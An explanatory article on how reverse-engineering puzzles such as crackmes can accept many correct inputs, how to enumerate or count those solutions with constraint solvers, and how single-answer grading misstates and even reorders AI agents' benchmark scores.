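# Marking AI agents' answers to reverse-engineering puzzles that have more than one correct input

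## Reverse-engineering puzzles and how an agent's answer is marked

A reverse-engineering puzzle is a computer security exercise in which the solver receives a program without its source code and has to find an input that the program accepts. People solve these puzzles for practice and in contests. Researchers now also use them to test AI agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools such as a shell, a disassembler and a debugger. The puzzles suit this purpose because the answer is usually a short string, which is easy to mark when only one string is correct. However, many of the programs accept several strings, and a grader that checks for only one of them can mark a correct answer wrong.

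Programmers write source code in a language such as C, with names for the parts and comments for other readers. A compiler translates the source into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out, and discards most of what helped a human reader. Function names often survive in a table inside the file, but an author can remove that table too. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) defines reverse engineering as the attempt to recover what a system does, or its specification, from an existing implementation. For a puzzle, knowing what condition the input must meet is enough, and the solver does not need to recover the original source.

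Analysts mainly use three tools. A disassembler prints the machine code as assembly language, one line per instruction. A decompiler turns that into C-like pseudocode, which is much quicker to read but can be wrong. A debugger runs the program and pauses it wherever the analyst wants to inspect memory.

### Crackmes, keygen tasks and flags

The classic reverse-engineering puzzle is the crackme, a small program written as an exercise. The pwn.college course page *Reverse Engineering* describes it as a binary that checks whether the player has supplied the correct licence key. Hobbyists exchange crackmes on crackmes.one, whose *Crackme Submission Rules* require an author to state the goal, have a working solution, and make the program give clear feedback on correct and incorrect attempts. The rules don't require that solution to be the only one, and an author has little reason to care whether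 it is, since the program itself shows whether an attempt is correct.

In a keygen task, the program takes a username and a serial and accepts them only if the serial is valid for that username. The solver has to write a keygen, a script that produces a valid serial for any given username. In January 2020, the blog binaryresearch worked through a program of this kind with angr, a toolkit that treats the input as an unknown and solves for it. For the username 24T5JFN9fU, the script printed ten different eight-letter passwords, and the program accepted all ten. Some differ only in their last letters (AZWPEPEM and AZWPEPMY), while others, such as CZCVWPCH, have little in common with the rest. Marking answers against one stored password would therefore reject valid ones, a problem that is obvious in a keygen task but easier to miss in puzzles that appear to have only one answer.

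Reverse-engineering puzzles called crackmes turn up mostly in capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), where teams solve security challenges. For each challenge, a team submits a flag, a secret string that proves it found the solution. Nishizaka and colleagues describe two forms of crackme in these contests. In some, the program prints the flag when it receives a correct input. In others, the input is itself the flag, and the program only reports whether it is correct.

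If the program prints a fixed flag, players who find different accepted inputs all get the same string, and a scoreboard that compares strings marks them all correct. If the input itself is the flag, ten players with ten different accepted inputs submit ten different strings, and the scoreboard credits only one of them. Some programs instead compute the flag from the input, for instance by using the input as a decryption key, and these may print gibberish when given a second accepted input.

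### One attempt, from file to submission

A toy makes the procedure concrete. Suppose the whole check in a program is this C function:

```
int check(const char *s) {
    if (strlen(s) != 2) return 0;
    int a = s[0] - '0', b = s[1] - '0';
    return a + b == 9 && a * b == 20; }
```

The rest of the program passes the user's command-line input to the function, then prints "Correct" if the function returns 1 and "Wrong" if it returns 0. The function's second line rejects any input that is not two characters long. The third converts each character to a number, so the character "4" becomes the number 4. The last line checks that the two numbers add up to 9 and multiply to 20.

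In *CrackMeBench*, a benchmark built from such puzzles, David and Gervais (2026) give every agent the same suggested order of work, which a human analyst would recognise. The agent first inspects the file. A standard utility identifies it as a Linux executable, and another lists the readable text inside, which here includes "Correct" and "Wrong" but no password, because the program does not contain one. The agent then runs the program on junk input, sees "Wrong", and learns where the input goes and what failure looks like.

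The agent then disassembles or decompiles the file, finds the place that prints "Correct", and works backwards to the conditions that lead there. In the toy example, it would find code that compares the length with 2, a sum with 9, and a product with 0x14, which is 20 in decimal. The names a and b are gone, but the arithmetic is intact. The agent uses this to form a hypothesis about the check.

Decompiler output is only a hypothesis about what a program does, and David and Gervais's prompt tells agents to treat it as one. For example, in one contest challenge that Nishizaka and colleagues gave to agents, the decompiled code suggested that a function verified the input, but the function was a decoy that the program never executes. Several agents analysed it anyway and derived a "solution" to it.

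The agent then inverts the check it has hypothesized, reasoning from the required outcome back to an input. Two numbers with sum 9 and product 20 are the roots of t² − 9t + 20 = 0, which factors into (t − 4)(t − 5) = 0, so the digits are 4 and 5. The equation doesn't determine their order. For a longer check, the agent would write a script or use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all the conditions. If the agent picks 54, it runs the program on that input, sees "Correct", and submits.

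Real attempts are less orderly. Nishizaka and colleagues model them as a loop of observing, comprehending and planning that the agent repeats until something works. The agent may alter the program along the way. When one challenge shut itself down on detecting a debugger, agents patched out the detection to continue debugging. Patching is an ordinary technique, but a patched program doesn't solve the puzzle, since anyone who can edit the toy can make it print "Correct" for every input. David and Gervais tell agents not to offer a patched program as their final answer. An accepted input is therefore any input for which the unmodified program reports success. The toy has exactly two, 45 and 54.

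### Two ways to mark the same answer

Suppose the toy's author meant the solver to find the string 45. This intended, accepted input is the reference solution. One way to mark a submission is to compare it with the reference solution, stored as an answer key. The other is to use an executable oracle, a grader that runs the original program, or its validation routine, on the submission and records whether it is accepted.

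The two graders give different results for the agent that submitted 54. The oracle runs the program with that input and awards the point because the output is "Correct". The answer-key grader awards nothing because the key lists 45. This is a false rejection, which means that a correct answer is marked wrong.

An organiser who hears about the problem might change the key to accept more answers. CTFd, a scoring platform for contests, lets administrators replace the exact string with a regular expression, a pattern that several strings can match. A natural pattern for the toy is "two characters, each a 4 or a 5". This matches 54, as intended, but also 44 and 55, which the program rejects. Marking either of these wrong answers correct is a false acceptance.

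| Submission | Original program | Answer key 45 | Pattern: two characters, each 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | accepts | correct | correct |
| 54 | accepts | wrong (false rejection) | correct |
| 44 | refuses | wrong | correct (false acceptance) |
| 36 | refuses | wrong | wrong |

An exact answer key can reject correct answers, but it never credits a wrong one as long as the stored string is itself an accepted input. This may be why the fault is easy to tolerate, since no solver receives undeserved points that others could complain about.

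Running the program can also produce a wrong mark. An oracle that runs the copy in the agent's workspace might be running a patched version that accepts anything. An oracle can also reject correct answers if it passes them to the program incorrectly. Many text editors add an invisible newline at the end of a file, and with that newline attached, 54 is three characters long and fails the toy's length test. The binaryresearch walkthrough describes several hours spent trying to find out why the program refused valid passwords, when the cause was this added newline.

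### Why contests use fixed flags

Despite these faults, contests settled on stored strings for practical reasons. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found in a report that contests typically follow the "jeopardy" format, in which teams pick from a board of separate challenges. The board mixes cryptography, forensics, web security and reverse engineering, so a judge that tested each solution would have to be a different piece of software for almost every challenge. A flag spares the organisers that work. CTFd's *Overview* defines it as the proof that a participant has completed a challenge, and the same string comparison can score every challenge on the board. It costs almost nothing to run and treats every team alike. More elaborate checks take more effort or money. CTFd, for example, lets organisers check submissions with their own Python code only on its hosted and enterprise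 versions.

The guide *Suggestions for running a CTF* recommends that flags be simple strings in a consistent format, so that players can identify them, and that the scoreboard ignore differences in capitalisation and stray spaces. These recommendations help players recognise and enter the expected answer, but they don't help a player who has found a different correct one.

The guide has a separate rule that a reversing challenge that checks whether an input is valid must accept exactly one solution. It calls breaking this rule "by far the most common problem-breaking mistake" in the category. If a challenge author cannot meet the rule, the guide recommends warning players in the description and providing a form, in effect an executable oracle, that takes any accepted input and returns a flag for the scoreboard. The warning dates from August 2022 or earlier, since the ecosyste.ms listing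 *Tips, Tricks, and Suggestions for Running a CTF* gives that month for the last change to the guide's repository.

*Challenge design*, the advice that accompanies the rCTF scoring platform, requires a flag for each challenge but only recommends a working solution. It tells organisers to confirm before the event that the challenge is solvable and that the flag is correct and well formed. No item on its checklist covers a second input that also passes.

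Contest organisers can recover from the omission because people are watching. *Suggestions for running a CTF* advises them to stay reachable throughout and to check the log of submitted flags for problems. A player whose program prints "Correct" while the scoreboard rejects the same string will complain within minutes, and someone can repair the challenge that afternoon. An agent working through a benchmark overnight has nobody to complain to, so the false rejection stays in the results as a failure unless a researcher happens to read the log of its submissions.

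In 2024, benchmarks began using flags from contests to mark agents' answers. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) took over 200 challenges from New York University's CSAW contests and kept each true flag in a part of the challenge file that the model could not see. The paper lists easy automatic checking as an advantage of the format. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 challenges from four other competitions and compared each submission with an answer key. It also included a solution script for every task, which shows that an answer exists but not that it is the only one.

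For much of that material, a fixed flag is sound. Everyone who breaks into a web server with a secret on it finds the same secret, whatever route they take. The doubtful cases are programs that judge the input itself. If everyone who understands the check must arrive at the same string, comparing strings is a fair test of understanding. But the toy's check leaves a choice between 45 and 54, and nothing in the file shows which one its author preferred, so an agent can solve the puzzle correctly and still lose the point. Whether a stored answer measures skill at reverse engineering or agreement with the author depends first on how many inputs the check accepts. Judging by how often organisers see the mistake, authors do not always know that number themselves.

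## Why one check can accept many inputs, and how to count them

For marking purposes, a puzzle program is a yes-or-no function, or predicate, C(x), which is true when the input x is accepted. Its solution set S contains every x in a set of candidates X for which C(x) is true. For the toy program that accepts two digits with sum 9 and product 20, X is the set of all two-character strings and S is {45, 54}. The reference solution is one member of S, and an exact answer key wrongly rejects any other member.

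Testing whether a given string belongs to S is easy, because one run of the program decides it. Finding a member is the puzzle itself and may take days. Proving by experiment that S has only one member is harder, because it requires ruling out every string in X except the one the author already knows. The 95 printable ASCII characters form about 6.6 quadrillion eight-character strings, and a machine testing a million per second would need about 210 years to try them all.

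Designers of paper puzzles have the same problem. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games, reports that it is NP-complete to decide whether a Sudoku has a solution besides the intended one, so no known algorithm stays fast on every instance as the instances grow. Yato and Seta developed a general theory of such "another solution" problems. As *The Complexity of Finding Multiple Solutions to Betweenness and Quartet Compatibility* (2011) defines them, the input includes one solution, and the task is to find a different one or report that none exists. Proofs in this area translate one problem into another so that the solutions correspond one to one, as *Ice Walk is ASP-Complete* (2026) does for a puzzle about drawing a loop. Knowing one answer therefore does not, in general, make it easy to find a second or rule one out. These are worst-case results, though, and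 a check of a few dozen instructions can still be easy to analyse completely.

### Where the extra solutions come from

Arithmetic inside a program often maps several inputs to one result. A byte holds a number from 0 to 255, and a sum or product that exceeds 255 wraps around to 0 and continues from there. Suppose a program accepts a byte x if 2x + 3 = v modulo 256. The left side is always odd, so an even v has no solution. An odd v has exactly two solutions, x and x + 128, because doubling the extra 128 gives 256, which wraps to 0. For v = 135 the solutions are 66 (the letter B) and 194, which is not a printable ASCII character, so only one solution remains if the input must be printable.

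With a multiplier of 4, however, more than one solution can be a character that anyone can type. The equation 4x + 3 = 135 modulo 256 has the solutions 33, 97, 161 and 225, and the first two are the characters "!" and "a". In general, an equation with multiplier a has either no solutions or as many as the greatest common divisor of a and 256.

Wrap-around can also produce solutions where ordinary arithmetic has none. The angr toolkit's documentation page *Symbolic Expressions and Constraint Solving* gives the example of multiplying x + 4 by 3, halving the result, adding x, and requiring the total to be 200. In ordinary whole-number arithmetic, with halves rounded down, x = 77 gives 198 and x = 78 gives 201, so no x gives 200. For a 64-bit x, the solver returns 0x3333333333333381, which is large enough for the multiplication to wrap.

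A checksum, a short number computed from a longer input, loses more information. If a program adds up the character codes and checks that the total is 197, it accepts "ad", "da", "bc", "cb" and 52 other printable two-character strings.

Some checks ignore part of the input. For example, a check that requires three characters, with "k" first and "y" last, accepts "key", "kay" and "k7y". Each ignored byte multiplies the number of accepted inputs by 95 if only printable ASCII characters are allowed, and by 256 if any byte is allowed.

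Comparisons can also stop too soon. In C, the call strncmp(s, "swordfish", 5) compares only the first five characters, so "sword" and "swordplay" both match. A loop that runs to the end of the player's input, instead of the end of the stored password, accepts every prefix of the password, including the empty string, for which it makes no comparisons.

Finally, the same value can be written in several ways. A program that uses C's standard routine for reading a hexadecimal number gets 31 from 1f, 1F, 01f and 0x1f. The routine stops at the first character that cannot belong to the number, so "1f!" also gives 31, and the program accepts it unless it checks for leftover characters. Similarly, a program that strips a trailing newline before checking accepts the string with or without one.

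### Checks that only one input can pass

In all these cases, the program turns two different inputs into the same value before comparing it with its target. A puzzle author can prevent this by having the program apply an invertible function f to the input and compare the result with a fixed target t. No two inputs then give the same output, so the only possible solution is the one found by running f backwards from t.

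Many common operations on bytes are invertible, such as adding a constant modulo 256, taking the exclusive-or with a fixed byte, or rearranging the characters in a fixed order. Any chain of invertible steps is also invertible. Multiplication modulo 256 is invertible when the multiplier is odd, so replacing 2x + 3 with 3x + 3 would fix the faulty check. For v = 135 the only solution is then 44, because multiplying by 171 undoes multiplying by 3. Encryption under a fixed key must be invertible for the recipient to read the message, so each cipher puzzle in *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) should have a single answer.

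Whether a check accepts only one input depends on every step between the raw input and the comparison. If the program decodes hexadecimal text and then encrypts the bytes, the encryption is invertible but the decoding is not, because capital and small letters produce the same bytes. An answer therefore passes in either form. If the program encrypts the input in blocks and compares only the first block, any input that begins with the correct block passes.

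### How many solutions to expect

When a program compares a checksum, a short calculation gives a first estimate of how many strings pass. Let there be N candidates. The author picks one of them as the reference solution, computes its k-bit checksum and stores that value in the program. This planted solution passes with certainty. If the checksum behaves like a random function, each of the other N − 1 candidates has a chance of 1/2^k of producing the same value. The expected number of accepted inputs is therefore

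1 + (N − 1)/2^k.

The planted solution is unique if every other candidate misses. Each misses with probability 1 − 1/2^k, and treating them as independent gives (1 − 1/2^k)^(N − 1) for all of them together. Since 1 − p is close to e^(−p) when p is small, the probability of uniqueness is about

exp(−(N − 1)/2^k).

Take a 32-bit checksum, which has 2^32 or about 4.3 billion possible values.

| Candidates | N | Expected extra solutions | Chance that the solution is unique |
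|---|---|---|---|
| four printable characters | 81 million | 0.02 | 98% |
| six lowercase letters | 309 million | 0.07 | 93% |
| five printable characters | 7.7 billion | 1.8 | 17% |
| eight printable characters | 6.6 quadrillion | 1.54 million | practically zero |

An author who tests the design only on short passwords could easily and wrongly conclude that the solution is unique. With a 32-bit checksum, a second solution is unlikely at four printable characters and likely at five, and at eight there are more than a million. Extra solutions become likely once N passes 2^k. Eight printable characters amount to about 52.6 bits of choice, over 20 more than the checksum has. With a 64-bit checksum, the expected number of extra solutions at eight characters drops to about 0.0004.

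Real contests use even shorter hashes. *Symbolic Execution and Debugging Synchronization* (2020) works through a login program that reads a password of up to 15 characters and requires its hash to equal the 16-bit value 0x8dfa. The program stops reading input at a space, which leaves 94 printable characters. If the hash spreads passwords evenly over the 65,536 16-bit values, about 6 × 10^24 15-character passwords pass. The paper's tool found one of them, and there was no reason to expect it to be the one the program's author had in mind.

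The formula assumes randomness, which can make its estimates wrong. A plain sum of eight printable characters lies between 256 and 1,008, so it takes only 753 different values, and storing it in a 32-bit variable does not add any. For a typical target, such a check accepts trillions of strings, not 1.54 million. The formula can also overestimate the number of accepted strings. The widely used checksum CRC-32 never gives two four-byte strings the same value, so the 98% in the table becomes 100%.

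A large solution set doesn't always matter for grading. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash with 256-bit values, must give the same value to infinitely many inputs if their length is unlimited. But no published method finds even two inputs that share a value, so a solver who submits a matching string has almost certainly recovered the puzzle author's. With CRC-32, a solver can find more matching strings with simple algebra. Comparing submissions with one stored answer is safe if solvers can't find a second accepted input. Proving that no second one exists is the surest way to establish this, but not the only way.

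### The same calculation in cryptography

Cryptographers know this calculation from Claude Shannon's unicity distance, the amount of ciphertext needed before only one key is likely to give a sensible message. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! keys, or about 2^88.4. English is predictable enough that each letter of ciphertext supplies roughly 3.2 bits of evidence about the key, so the unicity distance is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. With much less text, several keys produce readable English, and the ciphertext alone can't identify the right one.

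A version in which the analyst already knows some messages is closer to a crackme. In *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone (1997) consider someone who tries every key against known pairs of message and ciphertext. They call a wrong key that fits all the pairs a false key hit. For a cipher with K-bit keys and n-bit blocks, t pairs leave about 2^(K − tn) false hits, and the unicity distance is the smallest t that makes a false hit improbable. Their example encrypts twice with DES, which has 56-bit keys and 64-bit blocks, so the two keys total 112 bits. One pair leaves about 2^48 false hits. A second pair lowers the expected number to 2^−16, or one in 65,536.

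The formula for puzzles has the same form, with the N candidate inputs in place of the possible keys and the k bits of the checksum in place of the tn bits of known ciphertext. An answer is likely to be unique once k is noticeably larger than log₂ N.

Shannon's original setting also suggests how a human solver may handle an ambiguous check. A reader who expects English can discard decipherments that are gibberish, and a contest player who expects a readable flag can discard accepted inputs in the same way. If one of the 1.54 million strings spells out a phrase, it is probably the one the puzzle's author intended. But the program accepts the gibberish strings too, so a solver who submits one has still met the program's condition.

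### Listing every solution

For a particular program, an analyst can often replace the estimate with an exact list. This requires a formula that is true for exactly the inputs the program accepts. Symbolic execution produces such a formula by running the program on unknowns instead of concrete values. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) explains that the engine records each variable's value in terms of the unknown input, and the conditions the input must meet to reach the current point. At a branch, the engine copies this record, then adds the branch condition to one copy and its opposite to the other.

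*Writing a (toy) symbolic interpreter, and solving challenges, part 4* (Marechal, 2021) works through a licence-key puzzle. It joins the conditions along each path with "and", then joins the paths with "or", because any successful path is enough. It then passes the resulting formula to a constraint solver, which returns "unsatisfiable" when no values satisfy it.

A solver looks for any input that passes the check, which may not be the intended one. Kudelski Security's *angr management first steps and limitations* (2016) notes that solvers "give you solutions, NOT the solution". angr's basic command, eval, returns one possible value, and according to angr's documentation, readers who run its example may get a different value from the one printed. Two agents with the same correct analysis can therefore submit different strings.

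To list every solution, the analyst runs the solver repeatedly, each time excluding the solutions already found. In the toy program, the first run might return 45. The analyst then adds the condition "the first character is not 4, or the second is not 5" to exclude it. The second run returns 54, and the analyst excludes that too. The third run returns "unsatisfiable". Since the added conditions exclude only 45 and 54, there are no other solutions.

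*Implementing Efficient All Solutions SAT Solvers* (2015) calls each added condition a blocking clause and describes the loop as one of the easiest ways to build an all-solutions solver, because it works with an ordinary, unmodified solver. In *Sora*, a player known as archercreat did this with a short Python script.

An author who only wants to know whether the reference solution is unique can skip most of the loop and query the solver once for an input, other than the reference solution, that satisfies the check. If the solver finds one, the author can run the program on it to confirm that it is accepted. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the reference solution is the only one. angr's eval_one command performs this test, returning the solution but raising an error if more than one is possible. Its eval_upto command returns as many solutions as the user requests, or all of them if there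 are fewer.

The method works for any puzzle with a solver. *Mastermind is NP-Complete* applies it to the code-breaking board game, where excluding a solution requires adding another guess with a score. A four-peg code needs at most 14 further runs. In *Tatamibari is NP-complete* (2020), the designers of 26 grid puzzles adjusted each one by hand and reran a solver until only one solution remained. A crackme author could likewise add conditions to the check until the query for a second input fails.

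The list should contain only inputs, but a formula usually has other variables too, such as intermediate results and things outside the player's control, like the time on the computer's clock. If the clock value can vary without affecting the verdict, a careless loop lists the same password once for every possible time. Projection prevents this by listing only the distinct values of the input variables. Spallitta, Sebastiani and Biere (2024) built solvers that do this in *Disjoint Projected Enumeration for SAT and SMT without Blocking Clauses*.

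Their solvers also save space by leaving irrelevant variables unassigned. If a program ignores one byte of its input, a single entry with that byte's eight bits unassigned represents 256 accepted inputs.

### What "unsatisfiable" proves

The solver's proof of uniqueness applies to the formula, which may not match the program. In Marechal's puzzle, the formula can easily miss a solution. His interpreter handled one password length at a time, and he increased the length until a solution appeared. There was none at one character. At 26 characters, he found a password for the username "username1" that made the program return 1, its code for success. The program could also return 2, which he called an "epic success", and he found an 18-character password that achieved this for the same username. Someone who checked only 26-character passwords could prove the solution unique at that length without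 finding the shorter one.

Restrictions on characters have the same effect. Analysts often tell the solver to consider only printable characters because answers usually consist of them. In the check with 2x + 3, this hides the solution 194. If the instructions say that the answer is eight printable characters, the author only needs it to be unique among such strings, but that is not enough if the instructions only ask for an input that the program accepts.

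The formula can also differ from the code. An analyst may write it in ordinary integers when the program uses arithmetic that wraps, or follow only one of several paths to the success message. Tools often replace library functions with simplified versions, and the replacement for a function that reads numbers may reject leading zeros that the original accepts. If the solver runs out of time, it hasn't shown whether the formula has a solution.

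Errors of this kind are much easier to catch when the solver finds a second solution than when it reports that none exists. Running the original program once on a second solution confirms or refutes it, but with an "unsatisfiable" result there is no input to run. An author who relies on such a result should at least state the lengths and characters it covers, and try a few variants outside them, such as the reference solution in capitals or with an extra character at the end.

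### Counting without listing

The loop becomes slow when there are many solutions, because each one adds a blocking clause that the solver has to take into account. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) notes that these clauses use memory and slow the solver, but still recommends them for checking the results of faster methods. Spallitta and colleagues avoid blocking clauses. After finding a solution, their solvers reverse the most recent choice and continue, covering all the possibilities without repeating any. Even so, the login program has 6 × 10^24 passwords, which is too many to list.

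Model counting means finding how many solutions a formula has, without necessarily listing them. A "model" here is an assignment that satisfies the formula, not a language model. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) describes model counting as one of the best-known problems that are complete for #P, the counting counterpart of NP. An exact count can therefore be infeasible for difficult formulas, and researchers have put much effort into approximations.

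The leading approximate method cuts the solution set into small pieces at random, counts one piece and scales up. For each cut, the counter picks a random selection of the input's bits and requires the number of ones among them to be even, or odd. Each cut keeps roughly half of the remaining solutions, so after 15 cuts about one in 32,768 is left. If a check accepts 1.54 million strings, that is about 47, which a solver can list by the usual loop. Multiplying 47 by 32,768 gives an estimate of 1.54 million.

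An unlucky series of cuts can leave far too many solutions or too few. The counter therefore repeats the procedure with new cuts and takes the median of the estimates, as *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) describes for its tool pact. Choosing the cuts more carefully also helps. In the circuit experiments in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026), it lowered the rate at which a single call of one counter missed its target range from 1.04% to 0.55%.

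Users set the accuracy with two numbers. The tolerance ε allows the estimate to differ from the true count by a factor of up to 1 + ε in either direction, and δ is the highest acceptable probability that it falls outside that range. Shaw and Meel (2026), in *CSB*, use 0.8 and 0.2 by default, the standard values in the field. For a true count of 1.54 million, the estimate then falls between about 860,000 and 2.8 million at least 80% of the time. That wide range is precise enough for an author deciding whether to store a single answer, who only needs to know that the count is far from one.

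Exact counts are often feasible too. Shaw and Meel's tool works on formulas about fixed-width binary numbers, the kind angr builds from a program. It translates them into formulas over true-or-false variables and passes those to an existing counter. On 661 test formulas from areas such as cryptography and software verification, it counted the solutions of 640 exactly, while an earlier tool, SMTApproxMC, gave approximate counts for 111.

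To keep the counts correct, Shaw and Meel had to switch off many of the simplifications that make ordinary solvers fast. A solver that needs only one solution can discard a variable that appears in no condition, since any value will do. In a crackme, such a variable may be a byte that the program never examines, and a counter that discarded it would count one accepted input instead of 256.

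## What a single answer key does to a measured score

How many points an agent loses under a single answer key depends on how many puzzles the agent solves and how often its answer matches the stored one.

Let s be the agent's true solve rate, the share of puzzles for which it submits an accepted input. Let q be the match rate, the chance that a correct answer equals the key. Let f be the false-acceptance rate, the chance that the grader marks a wrong answer correct. Out of 100 puzzles, the agent solves 100s and gets credit for a fraction q of them. It fails the other 100(1 − s) and gets undeserved credit for a fraction f of those. The observed rate P is therefore

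P = sq + (1 − s)f.

With s = 0.80, q = 0.50 and f = 0.10, the agent earns 0.40 for correct answers and 0.02 for wrong ones, so P is 0.42. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive the same equation for medical tests, where s is the share of people with a disease, q is the test's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity.

False rejections lower the score and false acceptances raise it. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out which effect is larger when a language model does the grading. If the grader accepts a share q of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, an agent with true accuracy s gets a measured score of P = sq + (1 − s)f. The two effects cancel when s = f/(f + 1 − q). For example, a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones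 gives scores that are too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. An exact key accepts no wrong answers as long as the program accepts the stored string, so f = 0, P = sq, and the score can never be too high.

A single answer key lowers an agent's score from s to sq, where s is the share of puzzles it solves and q is the share of its correct answers that match the key. For a given q, the loss, s(1 − q), grows with s, so better agents lose more points. At q = 0.50, an improvement from 0.60 to 0.80 is measured as a rise from 0.30 to 0.40, and a perfect agent scores 0.50.

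The score alone doesn't show whether an agent solves few puzzles or often gives correct answers that don't match the key. An agent that solves 40% of the puzzles and always matches the key scores 0.40, as does one that solves 80% and matches half the time. It is easy to blame the agent for a low score. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that they at first mistook all but one of the grading defects they later found in their own benchmark for agent failures.

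### When the weaker model scores higher

An exact key lowers the scores of two models with the same q but keeps them in the right order. If their q differs, the order can reverse. Suppose model A solves 80% of the puzzles and matches the key on half of those, while model B solves 60% and matches on 90% of those. A scores 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and B scores 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. B scores higher whenever the ratio of B's q to A's q exceeds the ratio of A's s to B's s. Here those ratios are 1.8 and 1.33.

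Two models can differ in q because of a harmless habit. Model A might pass its formula to a constraint solver and submit whatever comes back, which is often a jumble of characters. Model B might add conditions until it gets readable text. Puzzle authors also tend to choose readable solutions, so B matches the key more often, even though the program accepts both models' answers.

Being more capable can also lower a model's q, because the match rate is an average over only the puzzles the model solves. A strong model may solve some puzzles that a weaker model can't and that have an enormous number of correct inputs. Each such puzzle raises the strong model's s, but its answer will almost never match the key.

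### Benchmarks with only a few ambiguous puzzles

Most benchmarks mix puzzles that have one solution with puzzles that have several. Let r be the share with several, and let q now be the match rate on those alone. If the agent solves both kinds equally often, then with f = 0

P = s(1 − r(1 − q)).

With r = 0.25, model A scores 0.70 and model B scores 0.585, so the ranking is correct. The two tie only when about 59% of the puzzles are ambiguous. But models near the top of a leaderboard are usually less than 20 points apart. If B's true solve rate were 0.75, B would score higher than A once just over 15% of the puzzles were ambiguous.

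On a small benchmark, individual puzzles matter more than these averages. With twelve puzzles, each is worth 8.3 percentage points. Suppose three of the twelve have two solutions each, and an agent that solves all twelve picks at random between the two solutions. Its score can be anything from 75% to 100%, and two such agents would receive different scores 69% of the time.

Running the benchmark again may not help. If the agent's solver returns the same string every time, the same puzzles fail in every run, and averaging makes the score more precise without correcting the error. If no agent matches the key on one puzzle, no agent can score above 91.7%. If only the strongest agents can solve that puzzle, the benchmark also loses a task that would have separated them from the rest.

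### Repeated submissions

Some benchmarks, such as CrackMeBench, which allows three, accept several submissions per puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has m solutions, all equally likely to occur to the agent, and the agent submits k different ones. The chance that one of them matches the key is k/m. An agent that found all ten passwords in the binaryresearch keygen example and submitted three would match a single stored password 30% of the time. If it could repeat a password, choosing at random from all ten each time, the chance would be 1 − (9/10)³, or 27%. An eight-character password checked by a 32-bit checksum has about 1.54 million solutions, so even 300 different submissions would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including the key.

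An agent might never use its extra submissions. It has a copy of the program, so it can test its answer locally, see "Correct", submit it and stop. Its chance of matching the answer key is then 1/m, however many submissions the rules allow.

If the benchmark tells the agent that its answer was wrong, the agent may submit the same answer again, and an exact key will reject it every time. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models and found that all of them became more likely to write a failed tool call again once the call and its error message were in the transcript. The most likely output matched the failed call exactly on 19% of the items, compared with 0% before the failure.

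The same problem can affect pass@k when each try is a whole run. An agent that writes nearly the same solver script each time may produce the same string k times, so its chance of a match stays at 1/m.

When the grader accepts some wrong answers, each extra submission gives the agent another chance to pass with one. If each wrong answer has an independent chance f of passing, at least one of k passes with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. For f = 2% and 50 submissions, that is 64%. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) derives this expression for developers who resubmit a useless add-on to a registry until its test admits it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a related effect in mathematics, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong the more attempts the model needed to get it. A generous submission limit partly makes up for a strict key, but it also makes a loose pattern such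 as "two characters, each a 4 or a 5" easier to pass by guessing.

### Correcting the score afterwards

Anyone who knows q and f can solve the formula for s. Since P = f + s(q − f),

s = (P − f)/(q − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a poor estimate of the share who have it, and gave the adjustment.

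Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969 lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, so more than half the positive results were probably false. The test wrongly flags only 3.1% of uninfected people, but nearly all the participants were uninfected. Likewise, if an agent solves very few puzzles, a small f can account for most of its score.

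With an exact key, f is 0 and the correction is P/q. It recovers the true solve rates of models A and B only if each model has its own q. The last column of the table uses the same q for both models, 0.70, which is the average of their match rates.

| Model | True solve rate | Observed score | Corrected with its own q | Corrected with q = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
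| B | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The shared correction divides both scores by the same number, so it can't restore the right order. It widens B's false lead from 14 points to 20.

Several recent papers apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how the corrected estimate varies in large samples, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) compares it with alternative estimators. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in q and f. In one of their examples, narrowing that interval to less than 10 points takes about 200 human-marked answers. They assume that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, so one pair of error rates can serve every model. This assumption fails for models A and B.

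*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can fail on real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. In the raw marks from one grader, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. After the shared correction it was 33 points behind, and the whole 95% interval (19 to 49 points behind) had the wrong sign. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with q − f at about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

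Correcting the two models separately removed the confident error, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, because dividing by a small q − f magnifies every uncertainty in the data. A method called PPI++ did better. It estimates each model's score from a sample of that model's own answers marked by humans, and uses the automatic grader only to refine the estimate. It put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

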